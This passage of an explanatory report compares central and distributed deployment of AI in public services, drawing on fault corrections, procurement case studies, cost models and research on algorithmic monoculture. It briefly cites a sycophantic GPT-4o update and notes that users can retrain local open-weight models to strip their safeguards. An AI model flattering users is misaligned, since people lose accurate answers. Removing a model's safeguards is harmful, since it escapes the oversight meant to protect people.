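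Engineers might have separated the faults sooner if they had sorted complaints by service and chip, because the faults affected platforms differently. The stray characters never appeared through Amazon or Google, and misrouting through Amazon peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Customers couldn't have done this sorting themselves, because they can't tell which chip produced an answer from Claude.

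Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its actions. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code Claude wrote worse.

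Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the forgetting bug from its engineers, and many staff weren't using exactly the same version as the public. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic said it would have more staff use the public version, release risky changes gradually and add "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

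| Fault | Began | Withdrawn or corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, complete on all services by 18 September | 30 to 44 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude overlooking the likeliest word | Late August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025, depending on the model | About 10 to 18 |
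| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code forgetting its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The reduction in reasoning lasted 34 days because Anthropic had made it on purpose and at first thought it was right. Users could restore the old setting, and the company added notices with instructions, but most kept the default. Distributed deployment carries the same risk, since an operator's ability to change a setting doesn't correct an error unless the operator uses it.

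Nolan (2026) describes the customers' side in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. She reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been open and pointed to its published explanation.

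Even the slowest of these corrections took less than seven weeks, far less than Michigan needed to stop MiDAS. Central control made the quick repairs possible, but the customers also had advantages that benefit claimants lack. Many were programmers who used Claude all day and could post exact examples of what had gone wrong. They could also move to a competitor, while a person accused by a welfare agency can't take her claim to another one. Australia's government also had central control of Robodebt, but it did not act quickly.

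### When every operator has to install the repair

Waymo could correct its whole fleet in under two weeks, but a vendor whose customers run their own copies has to wait for each customer to install the correction. An agency running its own copy has to find a time when the system can be offline, and if it has modified the software, it may have to redo those modifications first.

In an invented example, each of the fifty benefit agencies has a 20% chance of installing a correction in any given week. Agencies take five weeks on average, but about five still have the faulty version after ten weeks, and the last one takes about 21 weeks on average. If the correction closes a security hole, attackers can also learn from the announcement where to look, so the slowest agencies may be in more danger than before.

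In July 2025, attackers broke into SharePoint servers that organisations ran themselves. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft released fixes, and each organisation then had to install them and check whether intruders had already got in. The case shows how much work a single fault can create for thousands of separate operators. It doesn't prove that Microsoft would have fixed its own cloud version faster, because the attack didn't work on that version.

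AI systems can stay out of date for years. Many hospitals were still using Epic's old sepsis model almost three years after its replacement came out. Some may have had good reasons to wait, since a hospital has to retrain the new model on its own patients' data and choose a new alert threshold.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can lose the power to correct a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own equipment. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it can't alter or delete the copies they already have, and it may not know who has them. If OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o this way, the rollback would have changed only OpenAI's own service.

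*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes the spread of AI models beyond data centres. Compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese open-weight model, can run on high-end home computers. Cloud providers can monitor use and enforce restrictions, but neither they nor regulators can see what happens on a private machine. The user can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An error on that machine will go unreported unless the user notices it and tells someone.

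Large-scale use is easier to stop. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that serving an open-weight model to many people still takes specialised computers, usually in large data centres, where a government could intervene. They worry more about future networks in which volunteers' computers train or run a model together, with no central organiser and no obvious way to switch it off. No training network was fully decentralised when they wrote.

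A copy that nobody else can change also has advantages for a benefit agency. Sokhansanj notes that local models keep confidential records away from the provider, and that a provider can't raise the price or discontinue the service. The model also stays the same until the agency changes it, so staff can rerun a disputed claim from last year on the same version, and the developer can't install a bad update overnight. The agency would still have to learn about faults and install corrections itself.

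### One bad update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start properly and so couldn't receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, which took days in some organisations.

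Those computers belonged to thousands of separate organisations, but distributed ownership gave little protection. Some customers had deliberately stayed a version behind on CrowdStrike's main software, but that setting didn't cover this type of update, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages. Most of the organisations that escaped used another product.

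A correction can therefore itself cause a failure, as Anthropic also found when it removed its December workaround. An operator that immediately sends corrections to everyone ends the known error sooner but risks causing a much larger one. If it releases them in stages, a bad correction affects fewer people, but the known error continues for everyone still waiting.

The invented platform handles about 8,200 claims a day. Suppose a fault wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 82 a day, and a rushed repair has a 5% chance of halting all claims for a day. On average, rushing the repair would delay 410 claims, as many as the fault would wrongly refuse during five days of testing. A wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a day's delay, which favours rushing. But a halt would affect all 8,200 claimants at once, and caseworkers who might manage to review 82 extra claims by hand would be unable to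 review that many. If fifty equal-sized agencies shared these claims and installed the repair on different days, a halt at the first would leave it about 164 claims to handle by hand, and the other forty-nine could postpone the repair if it warned them in time.

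## What does running many separate systems cost?

Fifty agencies that install a repair on different days can warn each other if it goes wrong, but each needs someone who knows how to install and test it. Much of the cost of distributed deployment comes from paying many times for the same kind of work, though operators can share some of it without merging.

| Cost | Why separate operators pay more | What they can share |
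|---|---|---|
| Building or buying | Each develops a system or runs its own tender | Software, or a contract that others can join |
| Testing | Each repeats tests whose results don't depend on the place | General tests, followed by a short check in each place |
| Skilled staff | Each needs people who understand both AI and the service | A joint team of specialists |
| Security | Each has its own servers and accounts to protect | Security reviews of common components |
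| Connecting systems | Each pair of systems may need its own link | A common format |
| Negotiating | Operators must agree on what to share and who pays | Very little, since sharing more means negotiating more |

The cost of connecting systems can grow especially fast. If fifty agencies exchange claimants' records and every pair builds its own link, they need 1,225 links (50 × 49 ÷ 2). With a common format, each agency builds only one connection, but all fifty first have to agree on the format.

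### Testing one product 300 times

In an invented example, 300 municipalities use the same benefit checker, and each spends €400,000 on evaluating it. Together they pay €120 million. If they instead commission one shared evaluation, and each adds a €20,000 check on its own claims, they pay

€400,000 + 300 × €20,000 = €6.4 million

which is about 95% less. The local checks account for €6 million of that, so they are the obvious target for the next round of savings. But they are also the only part that could catch an error like the one Michigan's doctors found by testing the Epic sepsis model on their own patients.

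The municipalities could save money without all using the same product. If they used ten different checkers and shared an evaluation of each, they would pay €10 million in total, which is €12,000 more per municipality than with a single product. They might accept the extra cost to compare products whose errors differ. Real municipalities would also pay for extra contracts and training, but most of the €120 million is spent on repeating the same test, not on having a choice of products.

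An error in a shared evaluation can mislead all 300 municipalities. Hiring a second team to repeat the evaluation independently would raise the total cost from €6.4 million to €6.8 million. The cost of negotiating an agreement to share is harder to estimate. Sharing would still save money if negotiation cost each municipality less than about €379,000, but every municipality would prefer to let the others pay for the report and then use it for free.

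### Oates's theorem

The economist Wallace Oates showed in his 1972 decentralisation theorem that local governments do at least as well as a central government supplying the same amount of a public service everywhere, if each local government supplies the best amount for its own residents. The theorem assumes that the service's benefits stay within each jurisdiction and that any given amount costs the same to supply locally or centrally. *Decentralization in the Public Sector* (Wallis and Oates, 1988) explains that the gain comes from tailoring the service to smaller groups of people with more similar preferences.

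A small invented model shows how the theorem works and when it fails. Two towns use a benefit checker and must decide how many hours a day caseworkers should spend reviewing its decisions. After paying wages, a town gains

tx − x²/2

from x hours of review, in thousands of euros a year. The value of t is 8 in a town of office workers and 12 in a town with orchards, where more claims are unusual. Each town gains most when x equals t.

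| Who decides | Total gain if reviews help only the town that does them | Total gain if each hour is also worth 3 to the other town |
|---|---|---|
| Each town for itself | 104 | 164 |
| A central government, with one rule for both | 100 | 169 |
| A central government, with the best rule for each | 104 | 173 |

In the middle column, the towns choose 8 and 12 hours and do better than under a uniform 10-hour rule, as the theorem predicts. The theorem assumes that costs are the same under every arrangement. If each operator also needs a yearly test that costs 10, the two towns together pay 20, while a central operator pays 10. Local choice then yields 84, less than the 90 from a uniform rule. The equal-cost assumption often fails for AI systems, because a general test of a model costs about the same whether one town uses the model or a hundred do.

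The last column adds a spillover. Caseworkers who review claims in one town sometimes find a fault in the shared software, and the other town benefits when the vendor fixes it. Neither town counts its neighbour's benefit, so they still choose 8 and 12 hours. A central government would take it into account and require 13 in both. In this model, a uniform rule does better than local choice whenever the spillover per hour is more than half the difference between the towns' values of t, which here means more than 2.

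The bottom row depends on the theorem's implicit assumption, noted by Koethenbuerger, that the central government does not respond to differences in what places want. A software platform can store a separate setting for every town at little cost, so it doesn't have to impose one rule. The towns' remaining advantage is the local knowledge that Hayek described, such as how the orchards affect people's claims.

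### AI for chest scans in England

In July 2023 the English health service launched a £21 million fund for AI tools that help staff read chest X-rays and CT scans. The programme covered 12 regional imaging networks and 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The tools were bought regionally and installed locally. Each network chose a tool, and all its participating trusts had to use it.

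In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the networks from March to September 2024. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They studied three networks in depth, including two trusts in each.

The programme's leaders expected networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December. The three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. The first hospitals began using the tools in May 2024, five months late. By that November, 24 of the 66 trusts (36%) were using them, and by June 2025, eighteen months after the planned start, 43 (65%) were.

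Some of the delay came from dividing the work among local bodies. The networks chose the tools but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. In some networks, a lead trust handled the contract and the other trusts promised to adopt it, while in other networks every trust completed its own. According to Ramsay and colleagues, these arrangements delayed preparations by several weeks.

Trusts also had their own committees and forms for approving data use and patient safety. Many would not or could not accept paperwork in another trust's format, and some committees met infrequently. Trusts used different radiology software, so engineers often had to connect the same AI tool again in each one. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its software. Another used the programme to standardise, which delayed this AI tool but may help with the next one.

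Other causes would have slowed a national purchase too. Hospital staff were busy, especially in winter, and some of those judging the bids weren't confident they could tell the products apart. Somebody would still have had to train radiologists, check patient safety and connect the tool to at least one records system. Seven networks struggled to collect the baseline figures for measuring the tools' effects, partly because their data sat in several unconnected systems. The four months allowed between the fund's launch and signed contracts would have been optimistic under any arrangement.

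Disputes with losing suppliers are harder to classify as a cost of separate systems. Every network received queries from these suppliers, ranging from requests for feedback to legal challenges. A national tender would have produced fewer disputes, but a single successful challenge could have stopped procurement for all 66 trusts.

Ramsay and colleagues didn't measure how many months each cause added, and they had no centrally purchased programme to compare with this one. The several weeks they attribute to contracting arrangements are a small part of the delay, which was four to ten months for signing the contracts alone. Their evidence shows that local procurement duplicated work, but not that it caused most of the delay.

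The duplicated work also produced little variety. Sixteen suppliers bid and each network received 6.6 bids on average, but the ten networks ended up with only two suppliers between them. The panels' agreement on these two is less reassuring than it would be if the panels had been fully independent, because the networks shared specifications and example questions.

The health service had already centralised checks on requirements such as data protection and cybersecurity. Every supplier first had to pass them to get onto a national purchasing list, so the local panels didn't have to repeat them. The study ended too early to measure what the tools did for patients or what they cost. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* is the protocol for a later phase that covers both.

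### Germany's "one for all" rule

German governments have tried to avoid duplicate work by sharing software voluntarily. A 2017 law originally required the federal government, states and municipalities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. Under a principle called *Einer für Alle* ("one for all"), one state develops an online service, such as an application form for parental allowance, and the others use it. The IT-Planungsrat (2025), the council through which the federal and state governments coordinate their technology, described a formula for splitting the cost. States that use a service pay half, the federal government pays a quarter, and all the states together pay the remaining quarter.

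The formula doesn't make any state adopt a service. In July 2024, only 5% of the shared services were in use as widely as planned, according to a federal audit described in heise online's *Federal Audit Office*. Most of the others operated in a single state or municipality, and the auditors thought some might be "investment ruins". IW Köln's *Behörden Digimeter 2026*, a survey of online public services by an economic research institute, still listed the failure to adopt existing services among the main weaknesses of German administration.

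The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg, that state's audit office, found in 2026 that the shared parental-allowance service had become uneconomic after two years because maintenance costs kept rising, even though ten states used it. Those states will switch to an alternative developed by Baden-Württemberg. The auditors thought stricter standards would have helped, and that ideally the federal and state governments would have agreed on one platform for developing and running such services. But they judged other shared services that Baden-Württemberg supplies to be sustainable, and use of those is growing. The experience suggests that governments sharing software need to budget for running it as well as building it.

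### Seven similar assistants

German governments have repeated much of this pattern with generative AI. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026), a study published by the IT-Planungsrat, compared seven systems that help officials search, summarise and draft documents. Two were federal, four belonged to states and one to the city of Munich. The systems had largely the same uses and a lot of technology in common, including similar open-source software. By May 2026, Wachsmann (2026) had added Berlin's BärGPT to the list.

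A working group of the IT-Planungsrat (2024) recommended a common platform for all levels of government in the medium to long term. Little more than a year later, Tiemann and Wachsmann concluded that a single platform with majority support was unrealistic for the time being. The technology was changing so quickly that parallel development was almost unavoidable, and many projects were already in use and served different groups of officials. The two researchers recommended that governments keep separate systems but build them in similar ways, so that a translation tool written for one assistant could work in another. Governments could also then share security reviews of critical components.

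Organisations can also share a finished product. Hamburg's assistant, LLMoin, went into regular use in December 2024 after a year of testing. Behörden Spiegel (2025) reports that Dataport, the public IT company that runs LLMoin, claimed it could set up the assistant for another organisation in about six weeks. Dataport has a reason to promote its own product, but even a few months would be faster than building a new one. Lower Saxony was testing several assistants and planning to add Microsoft's Copilot. Testing several costs more than choosing one, but it gives the state a comparison that Hamburg doesn't have.

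On 5 May 2026, Baden-Württemberg, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia signed *Ein Zukunftsbund für Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2026), a letter of intent to make their AI platforms compatible. Baden-Württemberg had introduced its assistant, F13, in 2024 and published the code in July 2025. Hesse's AIGude was still a pilot, and North Rhine-Westphalia's NRW.Genius was in extended testing. The states agreed to spend no more than nine months defining common standards for connecting components, and acknowledged that developing and updating them would take considerable effort. Each state pays its own costs, and only the letter's confidentiality promise is legally binding.

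The states' systems are also less separate than their names suggest. NRW.Genius can use OpenAI's GPT-5 through Microsoft's cloud, as well as an OpenAI model that runs in the state's own data centre. Any state that offers the same models pays for its own application but still shares the models' errors. For now this matters less than it would for a benefit checker, because the assistants help officials and aren't yet part of formal decisions.

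No institution can make Germany's states use one system. Germany has set up a Permanent Conference of Digital Ministers to improve coordination, but it can't take binding decisions and depends on ministers to carry out what they agree (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026, *Governing AI in Federal Systems*). The report summarises a May 2026 workshop where the Forum of Federations, an international organisation that studies federal government, brought together 17 experts from nine countries.

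The federal government is also developing the Deutschland-Stack, a set of software components that every level of government could use. Germany's federal auditors, the Bundesrechnungshof (2026), found that the digital ministry had failed to identify how the component projects depended on each other. The ministry also hadn't set up reporting across all of them, so it lacked the information to manage the programme. Shared components save work only if somebody makes sure they fit together and are ready when other projects need them.

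### China's instruction to reuse

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued in October with the country's economic planning agency, cover how government offices should use large AI models. Provinces may run models centrally and supply them to the governments below. Prefectures, the next level down, must follow their province's requirements. Counties and smaller units should "in principle" use the models and computing resources of the government above them instead of building their own.

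The two agencies want to prevent "model silos" and list "redundant or ineffective construction" among the practices to avoid. They also consider fragmented systems a security risk and want each province to keep a single record of its models, datasets and computing resources. Their motto, "establishment in one jurisdiction, reuse by multiple jurisdictions and departments", expresses almost the same idea as Germany's "one for all". The difference is that a Chinese county has a higher level of government that can tell it to reuse a system.

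The guidance lets local offices choose uses that suit local conditions, and departments may train specialised models for complex work such as market supervision. The agencies don't recommend a particular model or supplier, so provinces could choose different ones. Comparing provinces might then reveal errors that all the counties in one province share. The agencies also ask departments to collect feedback from users, which could help a province find errors if county officials are willing to criticise their superiors' choice.

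China's approach should save more money at the start than Germany's, because a county that follows the guidance never pays for its own model. Germany's states have already paid for similar assistants and are now paying again to make them compatible. But the Chinese approach relies more on the province having chosen well. The Chinese document is only guidance, and it doesn't show how many counties had built models or have since abandoned them.

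### Unequal capacity

A cost that one government can easily afford may be too high for another. In the invented example, a €400,000 evaluation takes 0.04% of the budget of a city that spends €1 billion a year, but 4% of the budget of a town that spends €10 million. The town will probably skip the evaluation, as many small American hospitals do.

Whittington and colleagues report that workshop participants saw large differences in money, staff, infrastructure and data within federations. In some countries, several states have the resources to develop sophisticated AI strategies, while in others one state has most of the capacity. The Brazilian state of Goiás has passed its own AI laws and set up formal education programmes on AI, but some other states have barely begun. In Nepal, private companies do nearly all the research and deployment, so a government there that wants AI must rely on them.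 These examples come from a discussion, not from measurements, but they are consistent with the German figures.

German states had made unequal progress in putting services online before they adopted AI. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 43% of the services that IW Köln examined were online in at least one municipality or district, a much higher share than in any other state. In December 2025, Saxony ranked second to last among the states for putting services online, according to the Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Umsetzung des Onlinezugangsgesetzes* (2026). Its auditors wanted the state chancellery to have a stronger coordinating role and binding requirements for the other ministries, so coordination was a problem within Saxony as well as between states.

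Places that have already digitised their records can adopt AI more easily, and Whittington and colleagues warn that this could widen the gap between them and the rest. A government without the staff to run its own system will have to copy a neighbour's or trust a vendor. Shared evaluations help these governments most, because they would otherwise have none.

### The GovAI Coalition

American cities have tried to pool some of this work while each keeps control of its own purchases. In 2023, AI vendors were reluctant to give San José the information it requested about privacy and data use. Other governments had the same trouble, so the city invited them to a meeting that November, and about 50 agencies attended, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that by April 2026 the coalition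 had more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies.

The coalition published its first templates in March 2024, including standard contract terms and the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire for vendors. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called these two the most important for purchasing. (One co-author of that article worked for San José.) An agency with no AI lawyer can start from the standard terms instead of writing its own. If many agencies ask for the same terms, a vendor has more to lose by refusing. But every agency still negotiates and signs its own contract, so a vendor can accept the terms for a large city and reject them for a small town. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* guide warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even the strictest contract can't guarantee safety.

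The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions, such as what a system does, how its developers trained it and how well it performs. A vendor can answer them once for all agencies, and the coalition keeps the answers in a registry. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, checked whether those answers would help a buyer. They scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

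The vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got full marks for this. But 21 sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Twenty-two sheets disclosed little or nothing about training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". None of the vendors that reported results had tested their product on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer couldn't easily check or compare the figures.

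Some vendors treated the sheet as advertising, understandably, since many of the sheets are public and potential customers can search them. One told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another, when asked about performance, reported that its software cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. A buyer might want to know that, but it doesn't show how many of the reports contain mistakes. Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers. The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete, not whether it is accurate, so each agency has to judge the claims for itself.

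Kuehnert and colleagues see the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation, in which a vague answer can prompt an agency to ask a better question. This has some value, and the researchers worked closely enough with the coalition to have seen it happen. But each agency has to hold that conversation separately and needs someone who understands the replies. The coalition has shared the cost of writing the questions, but most of the €400,000 in the invented example would go on testing the product.

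The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for states to require a fact sheet from vendors before awarding or renewing a contract, and to adopt standard AI contract clauses. A mandatory sheet would get more vendors to reply, but they could still reply vaguely. Agencies would learn more if they also required results from an outside tester on a common set of cases, with a confidential annex for details that a vendor doesn't want competitors to see.

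The coalition could commission such tests. It is becoming an independent non-profit organisation, with a $150,000 grant to pay for the change, and plans to raise money from events, training and private sponsors. If those sponsors include AI vendors, the coalition will depend partly on companies whose products its members need to check. Its members could pay for the tests instead. A €400,000 evaluation split equally among 900 agencies would cost each about €444, provided that they all agreed to pay and the vendor gave the testers access.

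## Should the same case get the same answer everywhere?

Agencies that share the cost of testing a benefit checker can still give the same person different answers. Whether this is a fault depends on why the answers differ.

In an invented example, Rosa lives in Northfield and Mei lives in Southfield, the next town. Each has one child and earns €1,400 a month from two part-time jobs. Both apply for housing benefit, but only Rosa gets it. The table lists three possible reasons for the difference.

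| Source of the difference | Northfield | Southfield | What Southfield can tell Mei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate policy | Voters chose an income limit of €1,500 | Voters chose a limit of €1,300 and lower taxes | The town decided to spend less on this benefit |
| Adaptation to local conditions | The limit is three times the typical rent of €500, or €1,500 | The limit is three times the typical rent of €450, or €1,350 | Housing costs less here, so people need less help |
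| Arbitrary difference between systems | The limit is €1,500, and the software gives Rosa a risk score of 62 | The limit is €1,500, but another vendor's software gives Mei a 78, and a hurried caseworker refuses her | Nothing about Mei or Southfield explains it |

Mei can oppose the spending decision at the next election, and she can challenge the rent figure if it is out of date. If the software caused the difference, she was under the limit and the refusal is an error.

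One town may investigate scores above 70 and its neighbour only those above 90 because a council voted for it, because caseworkers are scarce, or because nobody changed the vendor's default. The settings alone don't show which, so an auditor can tell only if each town wrote down its reason.

An arbitrary difference can also help people find an error. If Rosa and Mei compare letters, they will have reason to suspect that one of the systems made a mistake.

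### The case for one answer

The main argument for uniformity is that like cases should be treated alike. But Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, point out in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but not at basketball.

If housing benefit is meant to make rent affordable, a single income limit would ignore a relevant difference between two women with the same wage and different rents. Equal treatment therefore allows the limit to vary with local rents, but it doesn't allow a refusal to depend on which vendor the town chose.

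Differences that come from deliberate policy are harder to judge. Few people object if one town keeps its library open longer than another. Many more would object if one town let officials refuse benefits without giving a reason, because they regard an explanation as a right that shouldn't depend on where someone lives. A national minimum standard could protect such rights and leave library hours to the towns.

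With uniform rules, people also know what to expect. A mother offered a job in the next town can accept it without wondering whether she will lose her benefit. Creel and Hellman doubt that people have a general right to predictable decisions, but they allow that published criteria might create one, because applicants spend time and effort based on them.

### The case for different answers

Southfield's voters pay for the benefit and chose the lower limit, so they have a reason to defend it. But Mei may have voted against that limit, and nobody in Southfield voted for a score of 78. Needs also differ between places, and the rent formula accounts for this.

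Variation can also give people a second chance after a mistake. Different people usually make different mistakes, as Creel noted in the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), but someone repeatedly assessed by the same model may be wrongly rejected each time.

A job applicant can get that second chance from another firm, but Mei can't get one from Northfield, which doesn't review Southfield's refusals. An appeal judge or a separate benefit programme that assesses her income independently could give her one, as long as neither relies on the original score.

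### Arbitrary decisions at scale

Private employers and lenders can mostly choose their own criteria, and Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision by one of them usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces hurts her own business. She would wrong the other applicants only if she owed them a duty to pursue her own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. Rejecting people because of their race does wrong them, but not because it is arbitrary.

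Creel and Hellman take a different view when many firms make the same arbitrary decision. Software can learn a bad rule from an accident in its training data. In their example, the few people in the data who attended Williams College all happened to be terrible employees, so the software marks down everyone who went there. If one firm uses the software, a Williams graduate can apply elsewhere. If most firms use it, or use rival products trained on the same records, she may be unable to find work in her field. They argue that exclusion on this scale does enough harm to need a justification, and that this rule has none because it doesn't help even the employers. They add that an accurate rule may not be justified either if it shuts someone out of enough opportunities.

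*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) calls the shared tool a bottleneck because people who repeatedly do badly on it lose many paths to a better life at once. In later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap, workable alternative would shut out fewer people.

Creel and Hellman's preferred alternative is to add some randomness. Suppose ten applicants are qualified and two equally accurate models each identify nine of them, but one always misses Juan and the other always misses Alice. If every firm uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each firm picks one of the two at random, the chance that five firms all miss him is one in 32, and the firms lose no accuracy.

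Choosing at random between systems suits hiring better than public benefits. The law defines who qualifies for housing benefit, so even one wrongful refusal denies Mei a benefit she is entitled to. If the town chose at random between two faulty checkers, it would only change which eligible people it refuses.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without a job, as long as the number of jobs stays the same. If every firm ranks the candidates identically, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second has to take the next one, so a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another.

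Suppose candidates A, B and C apply to two firms that have one job each, and Firm 1 hires first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms that rank the candidates, so every ranking is equally likely.

If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C comes last in two of them, and so has a one in three chance of being left jobless.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings (6 × 6). C is left jobless in two kinds of case:

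- Firm 1 ranks A first, which happens in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 prefers B to C, which happens in three of its six. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 prefers A to C, which makes another six pairs.

C therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again one in three.

The two arrangements can still exclude different people. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C. B gets no job, although neither algorithm ranked B last. If both firms had used Firm 1's ranking, C would have been left out instead.

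This example also bears on the worry that one algorithm would keep the same people out of work year after year. If the firms use different rankings and both completely reverse them the next year, they hire C and A, and B is jobless again. If they share a ranking, a complete reversal puts the person ranked last the year before at the top. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that it is far from clear which arrangement spreads jobs more evenly over time.

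They give a similar answer about social groups. Separate algorithms are safer for groups if extreme bias is common, and a shared one is safer if no algorithm has it. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm shuts out a group of ten if it ranks all of them at the bottom. It seems much less likely that 90 separate algorithms would all do this, but under separate algorithms people can miss out without coming last in any ranking.

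Some philosophers think fairness depends on people's chances of getting a job as well as on who gets it. John Broome argued in 1991 that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Separate algorithms might seem fairer than a single shared one because they give more people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that job candidates have unequal claims. Even if fairness required a 90% chance for one candidate and 10% for another, giving the first candidate the job for certain would be closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

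### What hiring records show

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of systemic exclusion on records from pymetrics, whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the others. On average, the software turned down about 42% of applications.

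Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each application had carried an independent 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 0.02%. That calculation is crude because some positions were harder to get than others, but the researchers also found that more people were rejected for every position than chance would predict. Some models screened applicants for several employers. The screening company also reused people's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect several applications.

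Pymetrics' models always give the same answer for the same data, so Bommasani and colleagues could calculate how applicants would have done at positions they never applied for. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions each to bring the rate of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

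This shows that the same people were repeatedly denied a human review. It doesn't refute Hedden and Raghavan, since the employers presumably still filled their vacancies with other people. It also doesn't show that the rejections were mistakes, because the researchers didn't test whether the games predicted good work.

Hedden and Raghavan think this matters little unless it changes who gets hired. They compare it to sport, where a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. Their argument seems right about the number of people employed, but it leaves out the burden of searching. Fifteen more applications take time, and an unemployed applicant goes without a wage in the meantime.

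The same records partly support Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that discrimination is easier to detect when everyone uses one algorithm. American guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants.

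One vendor held all the records needed to find this, but its researchers had published only the combined results. The outside researchers' data also had gaps, since only about 40% of applicants reported their race.

### When there is no fixed number of places

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument doesn't work if everyone above a fixed score succeeds, because a person is then more likely to succeed somewhere if the systems differ. They object that hiring could work this way only if extra jobs became available. That objection doesn't apply to benefits if the law entitles everyone below an income limit, because refusing Mei doesn't free a place for anyone else.

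In an invented example, 10,000 eligible people each apply to three programmes, for help with housing, food and childcare. Each programme wrongly refuses 10% of them, for a total of 3,000 wrongful refusals.

| | All three programmes share one checker | Each programme has an independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People who lose at least one benefit | 1,000 | 2,710 |
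| People who lose all three | 1,000 | 10 |

Separate checkers harm more people but rarely leave anyone without help from any programme. They also make errors easier to see. If the food programme accepts a woman's payslips but the housing programme refuses her for earning too much, she can show a caseworker that the two disagree. If a shared checker made the same error, all three programmes would refuse her, and their agreement would make the refusals look correct.

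The figure of ten is optimistic, because separate systems rarely make independent errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that outcomes overlapped in several settings where people already used machine learning, and that improving the models mostly didn't reduce the overlap.

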